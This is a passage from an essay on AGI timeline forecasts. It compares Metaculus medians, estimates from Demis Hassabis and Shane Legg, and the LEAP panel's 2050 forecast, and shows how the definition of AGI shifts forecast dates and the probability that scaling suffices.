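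One explanation is that they now expect a much shorter step from weakly general AI to general AI, which would mean they have changed either p or how much they expect AI to help with research. Another is that the question requires someone to test the system and announce the result, and faster progress doesn't necessarily make anyone do that sooner.

The crowd's numbers may not support such a detailed interpretation. A third Metaculus question has a median of 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Added to September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and only 357 people answered the third question, but the mismatch is still a reason for caution.

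Hassabis has used a demanding definition of AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

In early 2025, by 80,000 Hours' account, he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he said two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. He describes himself as "updating nearer and nearer", but the middle of the range has stayed in early 2029. Most of the apparent change is just time passing. He did give longer estimates in between, and compared with the three to five years he was still giving in June 2026, the middle of his range has moved about a year closer.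 (Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.)

In November 2026, his colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an even earlier date. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" by then at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. "Minimal AGI" is presumably a less demanding standard than rediscovering general relativity, so Legg and Hassabis could agree entirely about the technology even though their dates differ.

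A stricter definition of AGI can move the forecast date by decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts. LEAP, a panel of experts and highly accurate amateur forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median forecast in April and May 2026 was 2050. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published that October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The report grades its own predictions every year, and Lee asks how anyone could grade this one.

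The definition can't be the only reason for LEAP's late date. Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, was more optimistic about mathematics than most of its members, and even he expected much slower progress than there has been. AI researchers have made similar mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026.

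A changed definition also changes p itself, because scaling may be enough for one milestone and not for another. Someone could reasonably put p at 0.9 for AI that does most office work adequately and at 0.3 for AI that could rediscover general relativity. If that person announced a five-year forecast of 52% in one interview and 34% in another, it might look like a loss of faith in LLMs, even though only the meaning of "AGI" had changed. (These figures keep S at 55% and N at 25%, which is generous, since a harder milestone should lower both.)
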